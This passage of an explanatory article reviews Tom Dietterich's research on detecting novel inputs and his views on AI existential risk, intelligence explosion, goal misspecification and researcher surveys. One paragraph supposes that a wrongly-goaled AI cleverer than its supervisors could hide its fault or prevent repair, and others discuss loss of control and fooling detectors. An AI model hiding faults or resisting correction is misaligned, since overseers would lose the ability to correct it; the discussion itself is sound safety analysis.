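The bound is very cautious. In one set of trials on artificial data, with $a = 0.1$ and a target of catching 98% of new items, the method caught 97.5% on average using samples of 10,000. The theorem would require samples of about 860,000 to guarantee that rate. On six real datasets of measurements, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and they were higher on images.

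The bigger weakness is that the engineer has to know $a$. In the example above, if the engineer believes that 8% of the mixed sample is new when the truth is 10%, the formula gives a miss rate of 1.25%, but the system actually misses 20%. An overestimate is safe as long as new items tend to score higher than familiar ones, but it causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated $a$ by at most one percentage point, the false alarm rate rose by between 1 and 34 points. They had no method for estimating a safe upper limit for $a$ from the data.

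This is a serious problem when new objects are rare. If the engineer supplies 1% and new objects are in fact almost absent, the two curves are nearly identical and the formula returns $F_{\text{clean}}$. To keep the apparent miss rate at 5%, the system has to raise false alarms on 95% of familiar objects. Engineers can avoid this by collecting a mixed sample in which new objects are more common than in ordinary use, which the theorem permits. But the new objects must be of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the ones the system will meet later. That may be true in a survey of stream insects, but it will not be true when an attacker invents something new, and Liu and colleagues excluded such cases.

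Kumar quotes Dietterich as saying that the group could "guarantee, with high probability" that it would find 99% of new objects. Kumar explains that the guarantee depends on a representative sample and an overestimate of $a$, and both conditions are hard to meet on the road.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the new data. The proof also covers newer methods, such as *GHOST* (2025), and limits what anyone can promise about language models. The formula needs only a score, so a developer could in principle use it to flag questions that a chatbot lacks the knowledge to answer. But the developer would need a good estimate of how common such questions are, and would have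 to update it as people began asking about new things.

### The familiarity hypothesis

An image network turns a photograph into a few hundred numbers called features, each of which measures a pattern it learned in training. It then scores each class by adding up the features with weights specific to that class. A crude rule for detecting strange images, which flags an image when even its highest class score is low, works much better than checking whether its features are far from those of every known class. The distance check seems natural but works badly.

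Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argued in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the cruder rule succeeds mainly because familiar features are missing, and that the network does not detect new features at all. A network trained only on cats and dogs may have no feature for a trunk, so an elephant shows up as an image with unusually few cat or dog features.

Their simplest evidence was that, in a network trained on six classes of small photographs, images of those classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images of four new classes activated about 6. To check whether the missing features belonged to the object or to the background, they took photographs with the main object already outlined, blurred the object, and recorded which features changed. In the new-class image that the rule scored as strangest, features that normally respond to a known object accounted for 6.2 points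 of a total drop of about 7.5 in the highest class score. Across all 857 new-class images, these features explained nearly all the variation in the rule's strangeness scores.

They also tested three predictions, using the same 0.5-to-1 measure as the benchmarking study:

| Prediction | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The highest class score beats distance from known classes | Distance, then highest score, on six known and four new classes | 0.60 → 0.88 |
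| Hiding a familiar object makes it look new | Clear, then blurred, familiar objects | 0.67 → 0.54 |
| Training on extra classes helps | 10 classes, then the same 10 plus 80 others | 0.76 → 0.89 |

The first result is weaker support than it looks, because earlier papers had already reported that the highest class score works well and that distance often does not. The third result has other possible explanations, since training on more classes could improve a network in many ways. The blurring experiment is the most direct evidence, because it links the drop in score to particular features. Dietterich and Guyer also mentioned a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines became almost blind to lines in the other direction.

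Even the best of these scores is less useful in practice than its test results suggest. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers typically test on equal numbers of familiar and new images. Emmott and colleagues cite estimates that in computer security, only one item in 100,000, or even one in a million, is an anomaly. At one in 100,000, a detector that catches 80% of new items and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones raises more than 6,000 false alarms for every new item it catches.

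If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should fail in three ways. A partly hidden familiar object will set off a false alarm. An attacker should easily be able to alter an image of something new so that one class score rises and the object passes as familiar. And if a piano is lying in the road next to an ordinary car, the car will activate all the usual features and the detector will miss the piano. Dietterich and Guyer suggested finding each object first and scoring it separately, but that works only if the system recognises the piano as an object. They therefore wanted research on general detectors of "interesting image content", which could point to a region that ought to contain something familiar but does not.

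New things that closely resemble old ones are another problem. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it knows. In the stream survey, a leaf should be fairly easy to reject because it lacks most of the features of an insect, while a stonefly from an unknown species should be harder to reject because it has nearly all of them.

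## Existential risk: his arguments, the replies and the evidence

Dietterich discussed AI's long-term future with other researchers well before the subject attracted much public attention. In 2008 and 2009 he served on an AAAI panel on the subject chaired by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who later wrote two articles about AI risk with Dietterich.

Dietterich told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the panel was interesting but produced few concrete results. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), which is a set of notes rather than a transcript, he did not rule out runaway self-improvement but saw no evidence that it was likely. In the short term, he worried that criminals might build malware that imitates a bank's customers, or bots that spread rumours to move share prices.

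### Two articles with Eric Horvitz

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, signed it first, Dietterich second and Horvitz third.

In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (January 26, 2015), Dietterich and Horvitz responded to several famous people who had called AI a threat to humanity's future. They named three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, and a problem they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a machine carries out a badly worded command literally. They wrote that doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact," and that nobody should put AI in control of a potentially dangerous system without a high degree of assurance that it will behave safely.

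*Rise of Concerns about AI*, the longer article Dietterich and Horvitz published in October 2015, does not include the science-fiction line. They judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future", but said computer scientists must keep investigating it. They wanted deeper study of how superintelligence "or other pathways" might lead to even a temporary loss of control. If that study found a significant risk, researchers would have to develop safety practices to reduce it.

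In one of those other pathways, they pointed out, an autonomous system could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent because it has access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biological molecules.

They still thought five nearer risks were more important. They had listed three in January, and now added the handover of control between people and machines and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. Handovers had already contributed to airline accidents, because a pilot who takes over from an autopilot may not know what the aircraft is doing.

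Between the two articles, Dietterich repeated, in milder form, what he had said in January. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), a press release from his university, reported that he considered self-aware machines trying to exterminate humans to be more science fiction than fact. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said. He also welcomed Elon Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute and said the risks of AI were getting "long-overdue attention".

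Some of that money went to Dietterich, whose project on anomaly detection the institute recommended for $200,000. Kumar lists Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as funders of the grants programme. According to the project summary, an AI system should first make sure its actions avoid unsafe outcomes, and only then look for the most useful action. It would ask a person for help when it faced a situation it could not handle.

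### Whether AI could improve itself without limit

Dietterich had three arguments against an intelligence explosion. The October article relies on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem needs as it gets larger. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that an explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that complexity places on learning and reasoning, though they admitted that nobody had formally studied the question in depth.

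They did not spell out the argument, but a simple case shows how it could work. Suppose each extra step in a plan doubles the number of possibilities a computer has to check. A computer a thousand times faster can then look only about ten steps further ahead, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. An AI system that redesigned itself to run a thousand times faster would gain those ten steps, and the next ten would require another thousandfold improvement.

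His second argument, from the GiveWell conversation, was about memory. CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on in the 2000s, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks, and there was little research on how a machine should forget. His third argument was that nobody had a reason to expect a threshold beyond which intelligence takes off. In a video interview for Communications of the ACM, he attributed that expectation to a misused comparison with nuclear chain reactions, as if bringing together enough "smartonium" would set one off.

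The memory argument is the weakest, because a company can buy more disks and an AI system that designs a better successor does not have to keep running.

The complexity argument is better but proves less than it seems to. Exponential growth usually describes the worst cases, and many real problems are much easier. No known method solves every satisfiability problem quickly, yet SATzilla solved most of its benchmark problems. Human researchers also face computational limits, and they have improved AI a great deal. To outpace people, a machine would only have to do AI research better than they do. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves allowed that self-design might lead to "significant jumps in competencies."

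Whether there is a threshold depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In the simplest model, the first round of self-improvement adds one unit of ability, and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. The total after many rounds is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{if } 0 \le r < 1$$

If $r$ is one half, the total never exceeds two units, however long the process runs. If $r$ is above one, the gains keep growing until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips. Dietterich was right that there is no critical mass of intelligence, but this model still has a tipping point at $r = 1$. Complexity theory does not determine the value of $r$ for AI research.

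Many researchers consider the question open. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. However, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession within two years of first outperforming them at every task.

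### Whether a wrong goal is an ordinary engineering fault

Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. In the January version, the car drove at 300 miles per hour and ran over pedestrians. The October version reduced the speed to 125. In both, they said this was "not a new problem". Any system that deals with people has to work out what they intend, judge whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable, and stop to ask when it is unsure. They treated many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations of this problem.

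Dietterich made a similar argument in his interview with Kumar. He said the big risk is the same as in any software system, "that we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing." He added that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "didn't 'go rogue'" and only did what its programmers had told it to do.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because HAL kills most of the crew. People who fear a superintelligence usually do not expect it to rebel against its programming either.

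On the forum LessWrong, where many users think AI could end humanity, a critic attacked the January article in a post now titled *(misleading title removed)*. The critic argued that a problem can be old and still be unsolved. Judging what is reasonable takes common sense, which AI systems lacked in 2015, and they were also notoriously bad at noticing when they had gone wrong. More importantly, the critic complained that Dietterich and Horvitz had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a fundamentally different problem.

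The complaint about common sense is much weaker now that language models are fairly good at working out what a vague request means. But a system may understand what people want without being trained to pursue it. The point about superintelligence is also harder to answer. Engineers normally fix a faulty product by watching it fail, and the product doesn't resist. A system with the wrong goal that was cleverer than its supervisors could have a reason to hide the fault or prevent the repair. Asking for directions and staying open to feedback are safeguards that assume the system already accepts correction.

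Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected that the post was misleading. He wrote that the extract stopped mid-paragraph and had given him a very different impression of the article than reading it did. The critic replied that the science-fiction line was a real quotation, but offered to add the missing paragraphs and change the title. The fuller extract calls for more research on programming errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Steinhardt was therefore right that the authors took safety seriously, and the critic was right that the January article gave superintelligence little attention. The October article answers the critic better than the January one because it explicitly calls for research on loss of control.

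Dietterich also knew that some of his remedies were difficult. According to the GiveWell notes, Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld studied Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. They found such a law very hard to implement because the machine has to decide whether an action will contribute even indirectly to an injury. The main challenge for machines that consult people about difficult decisions, according to the notes, is making sure the machines can tell when a decision is difficult.

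Other researchers are divided, and their survey answers partly support each side. Grace and colleagues asked them about Russell's version of the worry, in which an advanced AI system carries out a request literally and produces a result the person did not want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. However, they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

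### What surveys of researchers can show

Grace and colleagues ran their surveys through AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Their 2022 survey received 738 replies, and their 2023 survey received 2,778 from about 20,000 invitations. Newspapers reported the 2023 survey in January 2024 under headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Dietterich was among those invited, but he read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher takes for granted. He said that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions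 but doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis."

The objection about assumptions applies to only one of the four questions on extinction or similar outcomes. Everyone was supposed to receive that one, and each person also got one of the other three at random. The 2023 results were:

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is extremely bad, assuming machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
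| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 2022 survey had far fewer answers, with 559 to its general question and 149 and 162 to the two extinction questions it included. The median answer to the general question was also 5%.

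The assumption is also easy to correct for. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever be built, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they are, then the researcher's estimate of the risk from them is 2.5%, which is still high for a risk of human extinction.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argued that the result is robust because the four wordings produced similar answers. She also defended the sample, noting that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot be the reason for the headline figure.

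That is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but it also supports Dietterich's other complaint. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be little more than a way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Losing control of AI is also only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the outcome in the table's third row cannot be more likely than the one in the second, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap between 47% and 51% could be chance, but the answers do not suggest careful calculation.

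Wording made a large difference elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Karger and others, in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

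Grace did not claim that the 5% figure was a reliable forecast. She told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern. The survey is good evidence that many do, but poor evidence about the size of the risk, which is what Dietterich wanted to know. He proposed instead to fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, and then to set policy accordingly. Most respondents agreed with him that more research was needed, since 70% in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Asked a separate question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

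### General intelligence, regulation and weapons

Dietterich's comment about machines that outperform people at everything fits with his view ten years earlier of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the same broad abilities as a person. According to the GiveWell notes, most AI researchers believed AGI was possible. Dietterich saw a strong economic case for automating what machines do better than people, but much less reason to automate what people already do well. This prediction has not held up. Wages are a very large cost, so a machine that does a job equally well for less money is worth building, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all aim to build general human-level or transformative AI.

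On regulation, Dietterich was mainly interested in particular products. In 2014 he saw a need for public discussion of what rules self-driving cars should follow and how a regulator could certify a medical device that keeps learning after approval. A certificate normally covers the product the regulator tested, but a system that learns may behave differently a year later.

He was cautious about banning autonomous weapons, which Russell and the roboticist Noel Sharkey were urging governments to do. According to the notes, violations of a ban could be difficult to detect, and even invasive inspections might not work. An autonomous drone might follow the military's rules of engagement more consistently than one with a human operator, but it would follow the rules of criminals or an enemy just as consistently if they got hold of it.
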